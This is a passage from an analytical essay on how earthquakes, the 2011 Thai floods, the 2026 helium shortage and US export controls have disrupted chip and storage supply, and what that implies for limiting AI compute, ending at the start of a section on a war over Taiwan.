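TSMC has recovered from earthquakes much faster. On 3 April 2024 Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years. More than 70 percent of TSMC's machines were working again within ten hours, and all of them by the end of the third day. The company scrapped some unfinished wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter. It put the cost at about NT$3 billion ($90 million) after insurance. The earthquake of 21 January 2025 was weaker but cost more, about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) after insurance. TSMC still expected revenue of at least $25 billion that quarter.

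The recovery in 2024 was quick partly because the fabs kept their power and none of the EUV machines were damaged. An earthquake that cut the power for days or broke those machines could be far worse. But buyers have overestimated the effects of earthquakes. After the 1999 earthquake in Taiwan, fear of damage sent DRAM prices up sharply, but a month later the expected shortage had largely failed to appear, according to TWICE.

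### Did the Thai floods set disk prices back for good?

In October 2011, floods hit the center of Thailand's hard disk industry, which made a quarter of the world's supply. Western Digital restarted one flooded plant in December, but others stayed closed until March 2012. Worldwide disk shipments did not recover until September 2012.

Branwen used disk prices to measure how long the floods had delayed progress in disk storage. Under his version of Kryder's law, the price of storage halves every year. He had bought a 1.5-terabyte disk for about $50 in March 2011, so a three-terabyte disk should have cost about $50 a year later. The cheapest one cost $200, four times the expected price. Prices would need two halvings to close that gap, so he concluded that the floods had set disks back by two years.

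One might expect prices to catch up later, since engineers kept working on better disks while the factories were closed. Branwen predicted that they would not catch up, but that the yearly halving would resume from the new, higher level. Even this was too optimistic:

| Date | Gigabytes per dollar, forecast | Gigabytes per dollar, actual |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 27 | 22 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23 |
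| March 2014 | 54 | 30 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 33 |

Branwen's version of Kryder's law was probably too steep to begin with, so these misses are weaker evidence of lasting damage than they seem. He quotes figures from Backblaze, an online backup company that buys disks in bulk. Its cost per gigabyte fell 45 percent between January 2009 and January 2011, before the floods. That is about 26 percent a year, so prices were halving every 2.3 years rather than every year. In Branwen's own table, the actual price per gigabyte fell 30 percent between August 2013 and August 2014, slightly faster than Backblaze's rate before the floods.

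Backblaze paid 4 cents a gigabyte for hard drives in September 2011, then as much as 6 cents, and did not get back to 4 cents until September 2013. Industry commentators had expected the market to recover within three months to a year. The floods probably explain most of the first year's delay. The second year's delay is harder to blame on them, because shipments had already recovered.

From January 2015 to January 2017, Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell only 26 percent, or 14 percent a year. If prices had started falling at the old rate again in September 2013, a gigabyte would have cost about 1.5 cents by January 2017, but Backblaze was paying about 3 cents. A delay from closed factories can't alone explain this difference, so something else must have kept progress slow.

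Mergers are one possible explanation, because the industry had shrunk from scores of manufacturers to three, which left less pressure to cut prices. The floods didn't cause the last of these mergers, since Seagate and Western Digital had each agreed to buy a rival in the spring of 2011, months earlier. Demand had also weakened as people bought tablets instead of desktop computers, and Backblaze wondered whether customers had decided that four terabytes were enough.

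The technology may also have been near its limits. In 2011, three-terabyte disks became cheaper per gigabyte than two-terabyte ones within a few months, but six-terabyte disks still cost more per gigabyte than four-terabyte ones after about three years on sale. Manufacturers had hoped to fit more data on a disk by heating it with a laser while writing to it, but such disks did not reach the market in large numbers until the 2020s. Weak demand for big disks would produce the same price pattern, so we can't tell from Backblaze's figures which mattered more.

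The floods probably set disk buyers back one to two years, and the price series shows no sign that they made up the lost time. The claim that the floods permanently slowed progress is much weaker, because all three other causes could have slowed it without the floods.

### What changes when a stoppage lasts

In all these cases the owners wanted to reopen as soon as possible, and they still had their engineers and most of their equipment. Other factories stayed open. Buyers could also draw on stocks for a while, which is why Toshiba could ship more flash in the quarter after its fabs lost power. These short accidents probably understate the damage from a long closure. Three months' supply of resin would run out during a two-year closure, and a government that closed several companies' fabs at once would also remove the spare capacity that customers turn to after an accident.

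But these accidents may also lead us to underestimate how hard companies would try to get around a deliberate shutdown. Dow Chemical had stopped making Sumitomo's kind of resin in 1991, and restarting would have cost only $3 to $5 million. Dow wanted Sumitomo to promise to buy five years' output first, and Sumitomo was reluctant. The head of Dow's epoxy business told the Chicago Tribune that he didn't want to spend the money "just to have Sumitomo come roaring back." If Sumitomo's plant had closed for good, Dow would have had much less reason to worry about that. A government that wanted a lasting stoppage would therefore have to close existing suppliers and keep new ones out. With leading-edge chips, the cost of a new fab would deter many new suppliers.

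## The loss of a third of the world's helium in 2026

Disruptions from factory accidents over the past thirty years mostly ended within months. The helium shortage has lasted longer. In March 2026 the war with Iran stopped helium production in Qatar, and the world lost about 30 percent of its supply within days. That supply was still missing in early November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Many chipmaking steps need helium, and several have no practical substitute for it. The shortage is therefore close to a natural experiment on what happens when fabs lose an essential input, but demand for AI chips was soaring at the same time, which makes the effects of the shortage harder to isolate.

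### What helium does in a fab

Helium conducts heat well, reacts with almost nothing and stays a gas at temperatures where other gases turn liquid. Fabs pass it behind wafers to carry heat away during processing. Even a slight temperature change can affect where impurities end up when they are implanted in a wafer. Deposition tools use helium to carry reactive chemicals, and technicians use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers because its atoms slip through gaps too small for other gases. ASML's EUV machines also need it for cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*.

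Surya Iyer, president of the Minnesota chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, estimated in CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* that 40 to 50 percent of the machines in a fab use helium. A fab has to shut down without helium.

Newer chips take more helium to make. Danish Faruqui, who runs the consultancy Fab Economics, told Business Today that helium is used in over 30 steps for a leading-edge processor, about 20 for the newest HBM and 10 to 15 for ordinary DRAM. He put consumption at 8 to 10 liters of liquid helium per wafer at the old 45 nm node, around 240 liters at 2 nm and about 375 at 14A, a node still in development. He described the increase as 35- to 45-fold, which roughly matches his figures for 14A, but his figures for 2 nm give a 24- to 30-fold increase.

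The direction is believable, but the amounts can't be right. One liter of liquid helium becomes about three quarters of a cubic meter of gas. At 240 liters per wafer, a fab processing 100,000 wafers a month would use more than 210 million cubic meters a year, while the world produces only about 190 million. The chip industry uses about a fifth of the world's helium, according to a trade association figure cited by CBS News. Faruqui may have meant liters of gas.

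### What stopped, and when

QatarEnergy, the state energy company, produces helium as a by-product of natural gas at Ras Laffan. Before the war, Qatar and the United States together supplied about three quarters of the market:

| Country | Helium supplied in 2025, million cubic meters |
|---|---|
| United States | 81 |
| Qatar | 63 |
| Russia | 18 |
| Algeria | 11 |
| Canada | 6 |
| Others | about 11 |
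| World | about 190 |

Reports differ by a few days on when Qatar's supply stopped. According to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, Ras Laffan went offline on 2 March after Iranian drone strikes, and QatarEnergy declared force majeure on 4 March, which freed it from its delivery contracts. Jacobs's *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply* gives the same dates, though both articles may rely on the same earlier reports. Tom's Hardware's later article dates the strikes to 28 February and force majeure to 2 March. The 2 and 4 March dates for the shutdown and force majeure seem more likely, since the articles that give them appeared within about ten days of the event.

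There was probably a second attack. Small (2026) wrote in *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* on 30 March that Iran had struck the plant the week before and damaged helium production lines that could take years to rebuild. QatarEnergy said the damage would cut its annual helium exports by 14 percent, only about 5 percent of world supply. Most of the shortage therefore came from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf.

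That helps reconcile two forecasts. Qatar expected repairs to take at least three years, but the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth thought the shortage would probably end the day after the strait reopened, according to Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026). His forecast still looks too optimistic, because the war had stranded about 200 of the special containers that carry liquid helium, and Small reports that moving them back into position could take months.

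The countries that make the most advanced chips depended heavily on Qatar for helium. South Korea bought 64.7 percent of its imported helium there in 2025. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan had been getting nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar, up from 46 percent four years earlier. Rare gases include neon and argon as well as helium, so Taiwan's figure isn't strictly comparable with South Korea's.

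### How chipmakers kept their fabs supplied

In March, Kornbluth warned that if the stoppage lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors might have to move equipment and get new suppliers approved, which could take months even if Qatar restarted. Another consultant, Richard Brook, estimated that chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply. Liquid helium is hard to stockpile because it slowly warms in its container, turns to gas and escapes, so distributors usually have to deliver it within 45 days of liquefying it. Late that month, the supply-chain consultant Cameron Johnson told Reuters (2026) that companies might slow chip production or eventually stop it.

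A six-week stock of helium lasts longer if some deliveries continue. A buyer that lost 65 percent of its helium, roughly South Korea's exposure, would use up the stock in about nine weeks (6 ÷ 0.65), and one that lost 88 percent would use it up in about seven. Manish Rawat, an analyst at TechInsights, told Business Today that fabs with advanced recycling could run for six to ten weeks without any new helium, and those with little recycling for two to four. But even a fab with ten weeks' reserve would have run out by mid-June if it kept losing 65 percent of its deliveries.

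At the end of July, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad disruptions to production, according to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026). So stocks and recycling can't fully explain this, and the companies must also have found new supplies.

Much of the replacement helium came from the United States. By mid-July it was the leading source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang 2026). CBS News found that US helium exports had risen 70 percent since the war began. Some suppliers were also drawing on reserves in underground salt caverns. On 27 March, the French gas company Air Liquide opened a factory near the Taiwanese port of Taichung to give chipmakers there more sources, though it must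 have planned this before the war.

Kornbluth expected distributors to put chipmakers first, and Small reported that chipmakers would outbid anyone. Since total supply had fallen, other users had to use less. A laboratory at the University of Chicago, which uses helium to cool the magnets in machines for drug research, was offered half of what it had bought the year before, and its head had to decide which machines to give up. Chipmakers faced some rationing too. One of Polar's three suppliers limited its deliveries, but Polar was still planning to double its capacity.

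Chipmakers can outbid other users because helium is a tiny part of their costs. Fab Economics put long-term contract prices at $15 to $22 per liter of liquid helium before the war and $22 to $35 by the summer. For buyers without contracts, prices rose from $40–55 to $85–110 or more. At $110 per liter, a fifth of the world's output, or about 50 million liters, would cost the entire chip industry about $5.5 billion a year. TSMC alone earns that much revenue in about two weeks.

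On 10 July China temporarily banned helium exports. Hsiao (2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*) took this as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last. China is not one of the biggest producers, and it still imported much of its helium in August, according to Li (2026, *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist*). The ban therefore removed little helium from the world market. Executives quoted by Business Today thought China wanted to protect its own users rather than hurt foreign chipmakers. Faruqui still expected the ban to increase competition for the remaining supply, because China would also buy more from Russia.

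### Did the shortage cost any chips?

TSMC's results show no sign of lost production. On 16 April, its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company had helium suppliers in several regions and a safety stock, and expected no near-term effect on operations (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He forecast second-quarter revenue of $39.0 to $40.2 billion, and it came to $40.2 billion, 12 percent more than in the first quarter (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

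TSMC also used slightly more of its capacity than in the previous quarter, which would be surprising if its fabs had been idle for lack of helium. Revenue alone is weaker evidence, because a company can sell fewer chips at higher prices. TSMC forecast third-quarter revenue of $44.6 to $45.8 billion and raised its full-year growth forecast from above 30 percent to slightly above 40 percent. These figures don't rule out a small loss of production, since demand was strong enough for TSMC to sell nearly anything it made.

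Some analysts had expected a shortage to push chipmakers toward AI processors and away from cheaper products. TSMC's revenue shifted that way in the second quarter, but helium probably had little to do with it. Revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20 percent, while smartphone revenue fell 4 percent. In the first quarter, most of which came before the shortage, high-performance computing revenue had also risen 20 percent, and smartphone revenue had fallen 11 percent.

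The evidence is weaker for the South Korean memory makers. SK hynix said in March that it had several suppliers and enough stock, but this is weak evidence by itself because companies have reasons to reassure their customers. Bernstein's estimates of third-quarter HBM revenue don't settle the question, because a global memory shortage had raised prices. Wang's finding that South Korean chipmakers had avoided broad disruption by the end of July is better evidence, though it doesn't rule out short or local cuts.

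Jerry Zhang, China sales head at VAT, a Swiss company that makes parts for chipmaking equipment, told Reuters in March that tight helium supplies were already affecting production at his company and others, and that transport delays were making things worse. His statement is the nearest thing to a confirmed loss, though he gave no figures.

The evidence of higher costs is much stronger. Helium spot prices had tripled by about October, according to Brook. TSMC warned in April that more expensive chemicals and gases might reduce its profits, though it couldn't yet say by how much. Its gross margin then rose from 66.2 to 67.7 percent. In July it forecast a fall to about 66 percent, but attributed this mainly to the cost of starting 2 nm production and did not mention helium in its prepared remarks. AFP's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026) reported that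 the investment bank UBS had predicted only "limited disruption" at TSMC from the shortage. That forecast has been more accurate than the warnings that fabs would shut down.

### The neon shortage of 2022

Chipmakers had faced a similar supply loss four years earlier. Many older lithography machines use lasers that need neon, and Ukrainian companies purified roughly half of the chip industry's neon. Their main plants, in Mariupol and Odesa, stopped work after Russia invaded in February 2022. Neon prices rose steeply, but no major chipmaker is known to have closed a fab for lack of it. Companies used their stocks, recycled more gas and bought from other countries. Jacobs reports that South Korea responded by pursuing local production and a wider range of suppliers.

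Neon was easier to replace in the long run because producers extract it from ordinary air, usually at large steelworks, and any industrial country willing to pay can build the equipment. Commercial helium comes from underground gas, and only some gas fields contain enough to be worth separating. New helium projects also take years and need investors who believe prices will stay high after the shortage ends.

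Between 2021 and 2025, Taiwan nearly doubled the share of its rare gases that it bought from Qatar, becoming more dependent on a single source despite the experience of 2022. The US government had been selling down its national helium reserve since the late 1990s and ended sales of crude helium from it in 2023. The Department of Energy designated helium a critical material in October 2026 but did not announce a new stockpile or spending alongside the designation, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE designates helium a critical material for chips* (2026).

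### A lost share, a sole supplier and a complete cut-off

Chip production continued after the world lost a third of its helium, even though helium has no substitute and comes from only a few places, the usual reasons for calling an input a chokepoint. Whether chipmakers run short depends on how much helium remains compared with what they need. If they use 20 percent of the world's normal supply and 67 percent of it is left, they can have all they want, provided that other users give up enough and somebody can deliver it. Chipmakers that always outbid everyone else would in principle run short only after the world lost more than 80 percent of supply, but contracts, transport and governments that keep helium at home would make them run short sooner.

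Without Qatar, the United States supplies about 64 percent of the world's remaining helium, assuming other producers' output is unchanged from 2025. If American helium were also lost, the world would have about 46 million cubic meters a year, and chipmakers use roughly 38 million. Nearly 40 percent of that 46 million would be Russian helium, which sanctions already restrict. A US export ban would therefore be far more serious for Asian fabs than China's was, though it would also hit the factories that supply Nvidia, Apple and other American companies.

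If a sole supplier such as ASML stopped selling, chipmakers could not buy new machines at any price. But the loss would hurt them slowly, because a fab keeps its EUV machines for years, whereas it uses up helium every day. AI companies already take nearly all of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, a form of advanced packaging, so they would gain little by outbidding other buyers, and losing a third of that capacity would probably reduce their supply of AI chips quickly.

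A complete cut-off of helium would stop fabs much faster than the loss of ASML. Rawat estimates that even fabs with advanced recycling could run for no more than about ten weeks. Nobody has seen a complete cut-off happen. The 2026 shortage shows that closing the world's second-largest producer for eight months falls well short of one, but not that one would be less damaging.

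## The export controls on China since 2022

Since October 2022, the US government has tried to deny Chinese companies advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Japan and the Netherlands have also restricted sales of their chipmaking tools. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who calls the goal complicated but says it was to slow China's development of AI. These controls are the closest any government has come to Branwen's idea of controlling AI progress through chip fabs, although the United States wants to slow only China while its own companies develop AI as fast as they can.

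### How the rules tightened, loosened and tightened again

The United States can restrict chips made in Taiwan because its rules also cover foreign goods made with American technology, and no leading-edge fab runs without American tools.

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands withholds the license ASML needs to ship EUV machines to China | ASML has never shipped one there |
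| October 2022 | US restricts fast AI chips and tools for advanced fabs | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China |
| October 2023 | US restricts those chips too | Nvidia designs the slower H20 |
| December 2024 | US restricts HBM and more tools | Chinese firms have already stockpiled HBM |
| January 2025 | US announces worldwide licensing of AI chips | The next administration never enforces it |
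| April 2025 | US requires a license for the H20 | Smuggling becomes more profitable |
| July 2025 | US allows the H20 again | China restricts imports of it |
| December 2025 | US announces that it will allow the H200 | Shipments stall |
| November 2026 | US restricts chips for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies | Too early to tell |

The early rules set numerical limits, so Nvidia knew exactly how powerful a chip it could still sell. The 2022 limits covered a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. To make the A800 and H800, Nvidia slowed the connections and left the arithmetic speed almost unchanged. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s over the following year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The later H20 had only about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200 but very fast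 memory. ChinaTalk describes it as arguably better than an H100 at inference (running a finished model for users). Chinese companies bought almost 1.5 million H20s before the license requirement of April 2025.

The H200 is the most powerful AI chip that the United States has ever approved for export to China, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. US agencies must refuse a sale if they judge that it would take chips away from customers in the United States, according to the think tank IFP. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that H200 shipments were still stuck in the spring of 2026 and that the Chinese government was pushing companies toward domestic hardware. Beijing's own choices have therefore caused at least some of China's shortage of Nvidia chips since mid-2025.

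Companies also got around the rules through other countries. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department said exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to any subsidiary of a Chinese company, wherever it is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether such sales had ever been legal without a license.

Renting was a bigger gap, because a Chinese company could generally use restricted chips in a Malaysian data center legally as long as somebody else owned them. The January 2025 rule would have limited where such chips could go, but the Commerce Department announced that it would replace the rule and didn't do so until November 2026. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

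Under the new rule, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Linked data centers count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips between buildings. Exporters must also find out who a data center's customers are, and if the data center refuses to tell them, they must assume the restriction applies.

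The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. It also requires licenses, with some exceptions, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

The rule also requires chipmakers and packaging companies anywhere in the world to get a license before handing over certain advanced chips, unless the US government recognizes the designer as approved or authorized. This gives the US government a say over which designers TSMC can serve. Designers based in some friendly countries, including Israel, can't qualify as authorized and must get individual approval.

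The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, and senators are considering proposals to track chips and align allies' restrictions with US controls, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### What China can make without EUV

Without EUV machines, Chinese fabs have to print their finest patterns with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. They split the pattern for a single layer across several exposures, which takes longer and leaves more room for error.

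SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, a 2026 report by Epoch AI. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should improve density by only about 20 percent, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage through 2030.

Little public evidence exists about SMIC's yields. The *Financial Times* reported in early 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's AI chips worked, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. Huawei has since moved to smaller dies, probably to waste fewer of them. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. By the textbook yield formula, a process that yields 40 percent on the larger die would yield about 58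 percent on the smaller one.

Chinese engineers are also trying to build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to make a difference until after 2030. ASML took nearly two decades to get from a prototype to commercial production, but the Chinese team can hire people who have already done it.

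Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips will have as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s because each chip is much faster than Huawei's. The computing power of Huawei's output will therefore be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even the most powerful version of Huawei's Ascend 950 has only about half the arithmetic speed of the four-year-old H100.

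HBM limits Huawei's production more than logic dies do. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

| Memory | Huawei AI chips |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of Huawei's chips therefore depend on foreign HBM. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before the December 2024 restrictions, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei's earlier chips relied even more on foreign suppliers. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies made by TSMC as well as Korean HBM.

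With only Chinese HBM, Huawei might make around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only 11 percent. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, it could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

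Comparing chips by arithmetic speed alone somewhat understates Huawei's capability. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2028 output will be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026, whereas Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. But communication between distant chips in such large systems can be slow, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well its systems work.

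Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a 2025 claim from within Huawei that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. Epoch AI's figures are strong evidence against this claim. Triolo told Pak that Chinese chipmakers still couldn't meet demand in late 2026, though he thought this could start to change in 2027, after four years of work on replacements for American tools.

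### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

Chinese companies have also obtained many chips from abroad. In the spring of 2026, ChinaTalk counted all the AI compute they could use:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
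| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

China's total, including rented chips, is about 14 percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Without the rented chips, its share is about 9 percent, close to the roughly 10 percent that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates for China since 2022. The same source puts the United States' share at 72 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, nearly as many as ChinaTalk counts inside China.

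A colleague at ChinaTalk also reached 2.8 million in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by estimating how much computing China's AI companies need. The two didn't compare numbers until they had finished, but the second estimate involves more guesswork, and the colleague admits that both could be wrong by similar amounts.

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is higher than ChinaTalk's. *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the compute inside China. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains and the other on the number of sellers in China and how much each sold.

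Court cases and news reports allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for most of these. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed many of them on to China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks found equipment containing only about 86,000. Most of these allegations are unproven, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. But much smuggling must go unnoticed. Epoch AI's central guess is that only about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered, a rate it based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected.

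Trade statistics provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' customs figures often differ, but a gap this large is hard to explain without smuggling. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no records for governments to follow later, whereas new production is easier to track.

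Rented compute is the least certain part of the count, because cloud companies don't publish how much they sell to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow it to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could train large models on rented chips, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. One of its readers objected that this delay shouldn't matter, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, because nearly all the communication during training is between chips inside the data center. Engineers in Beijing only need to send instructions and data and collect the results.

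### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. Separately, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model from 2026, was about eight months behind.

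In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the best open-weight models (which anyone can download) had trailed closed ones by six to ten months. The lag on these tasks therefore seems to have shortened, even though China's share of compute remained small.

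A lag of a few months is close to what simple arithmetic gives, even for such a large difference in hardware. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If Chinese companies always trained their best models with a seventh of the compute that American companies use, and methods never improved, they would be about 17 months behind, because training compute takes that long to grow sevenfold.

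But methods also improve. Suppose each year's improvements cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, which is at the low end of published estimates, and Chinese companies learn them immediately. Matching last year's best American model would then take about a twelfth of the compute used in this year's largest training run (1/4.1 × 1/3). A company with a seventh of that run's compute would be about nine months behind. On the same assumptions, halving China's compute again would add only about three months to the lag.

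This calculation is crude, because companies rather than countries train models, and a company with few chips can use a larger share of them on a single large run. But it shows that a lag of seven or eight months is consistent with hardware mattering a great deal. It also shows why denying a rival most of its chips may gain less time than expected while the whole field is moving so fast.

Chinese developers say they need more chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because it was trained with less compute. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research while his team needed most of theirs to serve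 customers. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) describes similar caution across the industry that month. Executives may have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, but DeepSeek had little to gain by publishing a weakness of its own model.

Weak software makes the shortage worse. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. This may be changing. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

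### Failure, success and copying

People who think the controls failed point to the small gap between the best American and Chinese models. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent. They can also point to Huawei, which expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Haishi Li, an economist in Hong Kong, told Pak that the controls raise costs and slow innovation at Chinese AI firms but are "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, who now have the home market to themselves. If those chipmakers eventually catch up, the United States will have lost chip sales to China as well as its leverage.

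McGuire argues that the controls work and should stay. He calculates that three million H200s would be more than China could make until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as an H100, so buying three million would also have roughly doubled the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

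A hardware gap should limit deployment more than the quality of the best model. A company trains a model once, but it needs more computing power to serve each additional user, however efficient its training method. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. This is consistent with a shortage of chips for serving customers, though Chinese firms may also charge less or have customers who are less willing to pay.

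The controls can't explain the whole difference in compute, because companies with so much less revenue would probably buy fewer chips even in a free market. But smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that if they could get enough chips legally, so the controls must have kept out a substantial number. The evidence supports McGuire's claim about compute much better than any claim that the controls have held Chinese models back by years.

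Chinese companies can also use distillation, training their models on the answers of the stronger models they are trying to catch. This can take much less compute than developing the same abilities independently. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it far behind leading American models on difficult cybersecurity tasks, although it beat GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. A distilled model might do well on problems that resemble the answers it learned from and less well on harder ones. If so, an average lag of seven months understates how far behind Chinese models are on the hardest work.

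Open publication has a similar effect, but in both directions. Chinese developers can read American research and see from finished products what is possible. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish their models and many of their methods, so American companies can apply any efficiency gains Chinese engineers find to far more chips. Scarcity may therefore make Chinese companies more efficient without helping them overtake American ones.

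The Chinese experience is also a limited guide to a worldwide halt in chip production, because Chinese companies have been able to copy American advances. They have stayed within months of the frontier while American companies, with several times as much compute, kept moving it forward. If every country stopped receiving new chips, there would be no better-equipped leader to learn from, and progress could slow much more than the gap between Chinese and American models suggests.

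## What a war over Taiwan would do to the supply of AI chips

A war over Taiwan would come much closer to halting chip production worldwide than anything described so far. The Chinese government claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. Most of TSMC's fabs are there, so an invasion or a long blockade could cut off chip supplies to American AI companies as well as Chinese ones.

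### How much of the supply is in Taiwan

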